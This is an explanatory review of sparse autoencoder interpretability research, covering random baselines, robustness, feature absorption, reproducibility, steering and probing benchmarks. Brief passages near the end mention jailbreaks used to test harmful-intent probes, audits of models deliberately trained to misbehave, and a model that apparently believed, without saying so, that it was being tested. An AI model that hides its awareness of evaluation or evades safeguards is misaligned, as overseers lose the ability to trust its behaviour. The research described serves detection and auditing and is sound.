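The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5 percent of the training steps, one autoencoder's explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions had moved little. The researchers suspected that autoencoders reconstruct well by slightly adjusting random directions, without learning new ones.

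They compared the autoencoders on explained variance, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. In causal editing, the experimenter transfers some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

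These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure.

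The soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall, and it can learn a good deal. If $d_0$ is a latent's starting direction, training can move it to

$$d=0.8\,d_0+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $d_0$. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.6 is far beyond chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the range of any latent. This is true if the latent has to point exactly at the feature, but partial alignment can be enough to have an effect, as it was for the steering vectors in *SteerCheck*.

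Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, which leaves a free component of 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691 and sparse probing to 0.637, but causal editing fell only to 0.681. This supports their view that some benchmark scores depend only weakly on how much the directions can learn.

Performance fell much more with the fully frozen decoder. With the JumpReLU architecture, it explained 0.58 of the variance, against 0.85 for the trained version, and scored around 0.6 or lower on causal editing, against about 0.73. Even this baseline used some information from the model, because its random directions followed the pattern of variation in real activations. With uniformly random directions, explained variance was only 0.43 for BatchTopK.

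Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of auto-interpretability and sparse probing, because both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder can still learn. The frozen encoder is a better null for these two measures. It kept about 60 percent of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing in sparse probing, and roughly 30 percent of its latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, including one that responded to names of sports teams.

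The frozen encoder does impressively well for one with random vectors, but the language model underneath was trained. That training presumably places related texts near each other in activation space, so a random direction can sometimes pick out a meaningful group. The frozen encoder's success is therefore evidence that the autoencoder's training contributes less than one might think, but not that the latents are independent of the language model.

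We can learn very little from the causal editing results for other layers and models. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, all versions scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that does nothing would score 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. The baselines match the trained autoencoders there mainly because none of them edits well.

Across all three settings, the fully trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better sparse probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a gap that wasn't significant is weak evidence that the autoencoders perform equally well. "Often surprisingly close" would describe these results better than "match".

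### Are the features or the scores at fault?

Early replies to Heap and colleagues mostly blamed the scores. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply attributed the result to problems with how researchers evaluate autoencoders and bet that latents from random networks would be much worse. Another pointed out that the paper's sample of latents from random networks consisted of single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe.

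Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders captured what a trained model learned, not that autoencoders fail to capture it. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their baselines as a way to improve evaluation, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new architecture and looking at the gap on each measure separately.

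Other evidence also suggests that the measurements are at fault. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using two of its measures because they are too unreliable. The others, including the sparse probing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, were noisier and worse at distinguishing between autoencoders than researchers had assumed.

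For the randomized language models, then, the problem is mainly with the scores. Several reasonable measures separate trained from random networks, which none should do if the latents didn't depend on what the model learned. The closest parallel among saliency maps is integrated gradients, not guided backpropagation, because the problem with integrated gradients was in the usual pictures.

The features themselves are also part of the problem. The synthetic experiments show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from few latents without finding the true features. The chess autoencoders missed facts that probes could recover almost perfectly. So even when a latent from a trained model scores well, it may not reflect anything beyond the words in the text, and it may not correspond to a concept the model uses.

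Comparing contexts can help with the first doubt. Suppose a latent labeled "enthusiastic praise" is active on "incredible" in the film sentence. If it is just as active on that word in "an incredible amount of paperwork", it may only detect the word, which a latent from an untrained network could also do.

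## Do sparse autoencoder features survive small changes to the input or the training run?

A latent that represents enthusiastic praise should stay active when a reviewer writes "marvelous" instead of "incredible". If it corresponds to a feature of the model itself, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find it too. Researchers have tested both expectations, and the more basic one that a latent is active exactly when its label applies.

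### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked latents much as earlier researchers had attacked saliency maps. They used autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and four sets of short texts: harmful requests, business headlines, sentences with positive sentiment, and sentences about art or the humanities. They changed each text by one token, either replacing an existing token or adding one at the end. They used gradients to pick promising candidates for the new token, ran these through the model, and kept the one that changed the latents most.

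They compared the $k$ most active latents before and after the edit. If $T_k(x)$ is that set for text $x$, then

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k}.$$

The attack reduced the overlap to roughly 20 to 30 percent. This was about the same as the overlap between unrelated texts in the study, though Li and colleagues had selected those pairs for low overlap. When the attack targeted the latents of an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text. The attack could also switch off about 90 percent of the individual latents that Li and colleagues selected to target.

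Li and colleagues then used probes on the model's own activations to check whether the model still represented the main concept of each text, such as harmfulness or positive sentiment. The attack raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, and did not raise it at all in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

The synonym test did not use the search. Instead, a language model wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The top latents for these versions overlapped with those for the original by 66 to 73 percent, so even an ordinary rewording replaced about 30 percent of them. But these rewordings did not switch any of the individually selected latents on or off.

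That last result tells us little about whether a synonym can switch latents on. The latents tested for this were the least active ones, and the adversarial search couldn't activate them either, probably because many of them are never active on any text. The latents tested for switching off were the most active ones, and these stayed on, so the turnover presumably happens among the weaker latents. Following one strong latent through ordinary text is more reliable than comparing whole lists of latents, but neither method is safe from an adversary.

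The adversarial result depends on how much a one-token edit changes the meaning. Li and colleagues assume that the change in meaning is roughly proportional to the number of edited tokens:

$$L_1\,d_{\text{edit}}(x,x')\;\le\; d_{\text{meaning}}(x,x')\;\le\; L_2\,d_{\text{edit}}(x,x').$$

In the film sentence, replacing "incredible" with "marvelous" barely changes the meaning, but replacing it with "horrible" reverses it. Both are one-word edits, so to allow for both, $L_1$ has to be close to zero and $L_2$ large, and the assumption then rules out almost nothing. The headlines were only 5 to 10 tokens long, so a single token could matter a lot.

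The probes don't settle whether the edited texts kept their meaning, because each probe tests a single concept. If the new token adds soccer to a business headline, the text is still a business headline, but a soccer latent should become active. Li and colleagues also found that the model's own summaries of the edited texts rarely reflected the new token, which is some evidence that the meaning survived. But they did not hold the model's output fixed, whereas the attacks on saliency maps did. The synonym test controls meaning better and found a smaller effect. Some of that effect may also be correct, since a latent for the word "incredible" should turn off when that word is removed.

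### Why weak latents drop out

The attacks on saliency maps exploited curvature in the network. Many autoencoders also have a hard cutoff, which is another weak point. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k=2$ and the top three scores are 5.00, 1.02 and 1.00. If the third score rises by 0.03, the third latent replaces the second, even though the second's score hasn't changed.

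In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the sensitivity of latents, meaning the probability that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it. In GPT-2, latents active on at least half of the inputs had an average sensitivity of 0.956 or more. Rare latents, active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, averaged 0.650 in an autoencoder with 3,072 latents and 32 active at a time, and 0.585 in one with 12,288 latents and 128 active at a time.

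The researchers then varied dictionary size and the number of active latents separately. Averaged over dictionary sizes, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.645 with 32 active latents to 0.497 with 128, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as sensitivity fell. The latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for the farthest, which supports the explanation.

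Dictionary sizes may differ in ways these averages don't show. If the largest dictionary with 128 active latents again scored about 0.585, the reported averages imply a score of only about 0.56 for the same dictionary with fewer active latents. The decline would then come mostly from the two smaller dictionaries. Huang and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on single tokens but averaged the activations over each text before computing the latents, so the rates could differ for a latent computed at a single word.

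One study tried to make latents more stable under paraphrase by adding a training penalty. The penalty pushes the latents that are active on the original text to stay above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, it raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in a Gemma model. Perfect sensitivity isn't the right target, because some rare latents may represent the wording itself, which a paraphrase changes.

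### Labels that cover too much

A latent that is stable under rewording can still have the wrong label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B whose latents another language model had labeled. One latent, labeled "references to coffee", was active on the token "coff" in both "coffee shop" and "coffin". When they steered against this latent in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labeled as being about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

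The coffee latent had a consistent effect on the output, so the problem is its label. A more accurate label would be easy to write, but it would name a string of letters, and autoencoders also find latents for strings of letters in untrained networks.

Some labels were too similar to tell latents apart. One layer had five coffee latents, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each of the five labels. The latent with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets. Another latent, labeled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens, so its label may describe only its strongest activations.

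The researchers picked their examples by hand, so we can't tell how common such labels are. They also found labels that fit well, including one for a latent that was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese.

### Latents that miss obvious cases

People usually label a latent by looking at passages where it is active, so they can miss passages where the label applies but the latent is inactive. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found systematic failures of this kind by studying the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known.

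In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a probe detected its first letter. Latent 1085 was active instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and its direction also contains a small amount of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with the probe was about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

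Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had absorbed the information about the word's first letter. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name that letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

The penalty on active latents explains why. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is $s+t$, and two dictionaries can rebuild it exactly:

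$$s+t=1\cdot s+1\cdot t,\qquad s+t=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{s+t}{\sqrt2}.$$

The first dictionary has latents for $s$ and $t$. Both are active on "short", so their values sum to 2. The second has latents for $s$ and for the combination $(s+t)/\sqrt2$. Only the combination is active on "short", so the sum is about 1.41. Both dictionaries represent other S-words with $s$ alone. The second therefore has the same reconstruction error and a lower penalty, even though its "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short".

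This works only because "short" always starts with S. If $t$ could occur without $s$, the second dictionary would need a negative amount of $s$ to rebuild it, and latents can't be negative. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, it absorbed the other, more general feature.

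"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Its measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. The paper studied first letters, which are an unusual concept, but the argument applies to any general concept with a frequent special case. A latent for enthusiastic praise could be inactive on "incredible" because a latent for that word has absorbed the praise. A latent for deception could miss a common type of deception in the same way.

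Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Huang and colleagues found that having more active latents makes rare ones less reliable under paraphrase. Changing the number of active latents therefore seems to reduce one problem while worsening the other.

### Training the autoencoder again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to find the one-to-one matching between the two autoencoders that maximized average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities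 were at least 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose found that only 42 percent of a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 latents were shared between training runs. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, an average of about 35 percent of each autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents still had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in Supreme Court case citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, but the other run had no similar latent. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, though.

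The results also depend on the architecture and the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 autoencoders for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs), and about 10 percent were unstable (at most 5 percent). The basic ReLU design had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar number of active latents it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

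Unstable latents also matter less individually. Removing four times as many unstable as stable latents still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings of words 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which leveled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens.

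### Changing the amount of data or the number of latents

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an autoencoder needs. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens and usually very close with 25 million. The latents took much longer to converge. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, using the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose:

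| Autoencoder | Tokens | Same partner for encoder and decoder | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner is a weak criterion. In one pair that met it, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

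The table would be easier to interpret with a comparison between two full runs that started from different random weights. If those shared only 40 percent of their latents, 29 percent after a tenth of the data would be quite good. The small and full runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. If the runs did start from the same weights, independent runs would probably share fewer latents than the table suggests.

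The features found also depend on dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) transferred latents from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated information already represented there. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Latents without a close counterpart tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

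Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that their latents can represent combinations of features instead of individual features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each color and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favors the nine combinations because fewer latents are active, which is also why it favors absorption.

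Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in practice by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so many latents may contain something the parts leave out.

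### Can different dictionaries all be valid?

Two dictionaries can be equally good without sharing any latents. Suppose part of a model's activations lies in a plane and spreads evenly in all directions. One dictionary has three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active latents, and by symmetry the average sparsity penalty is the same. But each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.7.

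*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable latents differed from run to run, but they lay in much the same part of activation space. That part has an effective dimension of about 60 to 65 percent of the whole, so we should expect some of the overlap by chance. The paper also tests the idea on artificial data, with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

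In such cases more data can't help. Ghosh and colleagues proved that training on less data eventually leads to the same latents if several conditions hold, including that training finds the best solution and that all best solutions contain the same latents. The plane violates the second condition. Paulo and Belrose emphasize failures of the first, which occur because the loss has many local optima and different starting weights lead to different ones. Some of the variation seems avoidable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across runs and trained it briefly, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

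Whether the dictionaries are all valid depends on what we use them for. Both dictionaries for the plane are valid ways to reconstruct activations, but they conflict as claims about the model's own units, and reconstruction accuracy can't settle the conflict. To test them, we would have to intervene on the directions and see whether later layers respond differently to some of them. If those layers respond the same way to every direction in the plane, the plane itself is a better candidate for a unit than any latent.

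Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible for steering or for detecting a concept with known examples, but it works less well for a safety audit that searches for concepts nobody has thought of. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in one dictionary has learned little, because a second run or a larger dictionary might contain one, and latents with other labels might have absorbed the concept.

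## Do these methods beat simpler ones on tasks with a checkable answer?

Suppose a company wants to catch harmful requests to its language model, and a probe on the model's activations catches 80 percent of them, while probes on untrained copies of the model catch only 60 percent. The probe passes the randomization test, but if a list of keywords catches 90 percent, the company has little reason to use the probe instead. A randomization test doesn't show whether a simpler method works better, because it only compares a method's results on the trained model with its results on an untrained one.

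A method can also fail the earlier tests and still be useful. Two sparse autoencoders might have almost no latents in common, but if each has a latent that detects 95 percent of harmful requests, the company can use either. Guided backpropagation often fails the randomization test, yet Binder and colleagues found it better than the plain gradient at identifying regions that mattered to the output.

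When a task has a checkable answer, researchers can compare these methods with simpler ones without first agreeing on what a correct explanation would look like. Success on the task doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, though, since a latent labeled "harmful intent" could do well by detecting the word "bomb".

### Steering toward a named concept

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a method can make Gemma 2 work a given concept into its answers. The model gets an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and the method has to bring in baseball, for example. Another language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads as fluent English ($f$). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the overall score as the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

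$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}.$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A vector that makes the model repeat "baseball" endlessly therefore gets no credit.

The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 9B with concepts from two layers. The last two rows come from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), and the others come from AxBench.

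| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean-difference steering vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, rerun with a filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The prompting method has a language model write an instruction to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detecting and steering. In AxBench's own results, prompting scored more than five times as high as the latents and more than three times as high as the standard steering vector.

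Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions. That unfairness doesn't matter to someone who just wants a poem about baseball. Steering is more likely to be worth the effort where prompting doesn't work. For instance, a safety tester can't make a model stop suspecting a test just by telling it there isn't one.

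Arad and colleagues attribute much of the latents' poor performance to how researchers choose them. Researchers usually look at the texts that activate a latent, but those texts may not show how the latent affects the output. In one layer of Gemma 2, a latent was active on the word "primary", but steering with it had no visible effect until the steering was so strong that the model wrote "school" over and over. Steering with another latent, whose direction favored the word "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, although the texts that activated that latent had little to do with hair.

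To find latents of the second sort, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most favors. They then amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and check the token from this list that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and probability $p$, let

$$P=\Big(1-\frac rV\Big)p.$$

The latent's output score is the increase in $P$ caused by the amplification. Computing it takes one forward pass and no labeled examples. Latents with high output scores were mostly in the later layers, and few of them were also good at detecting the tokens they promoted. This agrees with Torop and colleagues' finding that attention heads that were good detectors sometimes steered the model in the wrong direction.

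Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave the results in the last row of the table. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe compares their filtered latents with AxBench's unfiltered ones.

The rest of the improvement came before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions or that the judge was unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging could matter too. By their description, they averaged each rating over a concept's test answers and then took the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each answer separately. For example, if one fluent answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another does the reverse, each scores 0 separately. Averaging their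 ratings first gives $c=1$, $i=1$ and $f=2$, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can raise the score but never lower it, so I would not rely on comparisons between the last two rows and the others.

The filter also removes concepts. In a separate sample of latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already excluded about 60 percent of the latents. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts for which the dictionary has a latent that steers well, while prompting was tested on all concepts. Even with this advantage, the filtered latents scored about half as high as prompting. They came close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, which is a good result for directions that nobody trained on examples of the concept.

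Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve the labels instead. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and measured the share of each post's tokens on which each latent was active. If a high share predicted a user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", they labeled the latent with that tag. On several forums, steering with latents chosen this way worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting.

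But their LoRA score came from AxBench, and they did not rerun LoRA on the new concepts. LoRA might have improved too, since prompting also did better with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatically written descriptions. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all. The best evidence for the new labels is that steering scored almost as high as prompting for including the concept, whereas it scored much lower than prompting with the original labels.

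Dropping the output score from Jørgensen and Hansen's selection of latents made only a modest difference. This is surprising because Arad and colleagues had concluded that the texts that activate a latent are little help in predicting how well it steers. The two results may concern different kinds of latents. Arad and colleagues looked for overlap between individual tokens, which favors latents that detect a word, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for latents that stay active through much of a post, which favors latents for a topic.

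Choosing latents is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activity best correlates with a behavior is not the best way to steer toward it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used only decoder directions to try to predict how hard a latent is to steer with. They measured how many other directions lie near the latent's own and how close they are. The rank correlation between these measures and the required steering strength reached 0.546 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, though, the measures predicted only whether a latent would work at all, not how much steering strength it needed.

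### Do more readable autoencoders steer better?

People often choose an autoencoder because its latents have good descriptions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested whether this also helps with steering, by scoring 90 autoencoders on both. Ninety autoencoders form 4,005 pairs. A pair counts as concordant if the more interpretable autoencoder also steers better, and as discordant if it steers worse. Without ties, the measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is

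$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant}-\text{discordant}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The result was 0.298, with an interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Comparing only autoencoders that differ in a single design choice lowered the result slightly, to about 0.25.

The link was strongest for autoencoders with few active latents. It weakened as that number grew, and sometimes reversed. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had underrated latents by using autoencoders with many active latents, but sparsity made little difference in their own comparison.

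A developer choosing between two autoencoders can therefore treat interpretability as a weak hint of which will steer better. The study compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether an autoencoder's most readable latent is a good choice for steering. The latent for "primary" steered badly even though it was perfectly readable.

### Detecting a concept

Anything a probe can read from an autoencoder's latents is also in the activation, because the encoder computes the latents from the activation alone. The latents can still help by making that information easier to use. If one latent already represents the concept, a researcher only needs to find it and set a threshold, instead of fitting thousands of weights. Latents should therefore help most when labels are few or unreliable, or when the test data differ from the training data.

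Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested for this advantage in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that probes on latents did not consistently beat ordinary baselines, even under difficult conditions. Simple methods without an autoencoder also achieved similar results on three tasks that latents had at first seemed good at: exposing spurious correlations, exposing badly labeled datasets, and classifying texts from many tokens at once.

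*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, reports that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers worked harder on the baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. They had wanted autoencoders to win, so this is fairly convincing. They also warn that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations better but aren't necessarily better at such tasks. AxBench also includes a detection test, in which the mean difference between activations with and without the concept was among the best detectors, and autoencoder latents again weren't competitive.

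In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task closer to practice. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, phrasings designed to get around a model's safeguards, and they kept certain jailbreaks for testing only. They expected a probe on a few interpretable autoencoder latents to be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to pick up accidental features of the training jailbreaks. But the linear probes were nearly perfect, and the autoencoder probes did worse on the new jailbreaks.

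A nearly perfect baseline leaves little room for another method to do better, but that doesn't explain why the latents did worse. One possible reason is that reconstruction leaves out part of the activation, and the missing part may help identify harmful intent. Absorption could also be the reason, because a latent for harmful intent could stay inactive on prompts that a more specific latent covers.

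Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically. The same results favor concept probes, which take less compute than autoencoders and did better. They don't remove the earlier doubts about what probes detect, since new jailbreaks test only one way the data can change.

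### Finding what nobody has named

In every task so far, researchers know the concept in advance, so they can write a prompt or train a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders have a better chance of beating these simpler methods when nobody knows what to look for. TCAV requires users to choose a concept to test, so it could expose the planted hospital tag only to those who thought to test for it.

Autoencoders can find concepts that no one has labeled, such as the DNA sequences in Bricken and colleagues' study. The spurious correlations that Kantamneni and colleagues found with latents were also real discoveries, though simpler methods could find them too.

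A method can also meet a lower standard when it is used for discovery. If an auditor gets ten leads and one exposes a serious flaw, the auditor can verify that one by other means and has lost some time on the other nine. It doesn't matter much whether a second autoencoder would have produced the same ten. Finding no lead is still weak evidence that there is no flaw, because autoencoders can miss most features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data.

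In some audits, researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way, and an auditor who doesn't know the flaw has to find it. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can check the auditor's answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used this test for a new tool developed at Anthropic.

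A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the reconstruction error small:

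$$\big\|h-R(V(h))\big\|^2.$$

The descriptions can mention things that the text only implies, such as a user's occupation. In the automated audit, AI agents with the tool were better at finding the flaw in a deliberately misaligned model than agents with baseline tools. They could succeed even without access to the data used to train the model to misbehave, which matters because that data may reveal the flaw directly.

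The detection studies failed to find this kind of evidence for sparse autoencoders. An agent's final answer can be checked without knowing whether each description was accurate, and the comparison with other agents measures what the tool adds. However, a planted flaw may be easier to spot than an accidental one. Giving some agents descriptions of unrelated activations would also help test whether agents benefit from the content of the descriptions or only from having more ideas to pursue.

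The same doubts apply to the descriptions as to latents. Training rewards reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. Two different descriptions could allow equally good reconstructions, and in principle the two models could come to use ordinary words with meanings only they share. In practice, the descriptions read plausibly and became more informative over training.

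Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It pointed to cases where the model seemed to believe, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody had planted this belief, so there was no known answer to check against, but the researchers corroborated the findings with other methods. It is sensible to use explanations that may be wrong as leads for an investigation that doesn't depend on them.

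### Are single neurons a better baseline?

Most comparisons set sparse autoencoders against prompts, probes or mean differences. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued for a simpler alternative that needs no training at all. Each layer of a transformer contains a network called an MLP, and its units, called neurons, each add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output vector $w_i$, the layer's MLP adds

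$$\sum_i a_i w_i.$$

This has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, except that the vectors are part of the model itself. Two auditors examining the same model will therefore find the same neurons, whereas two training runs of an autoencoder can produce different latents.

Researchers moved away from studying individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that weak tools and older network designs caused much of this impression. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these sides had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and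 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

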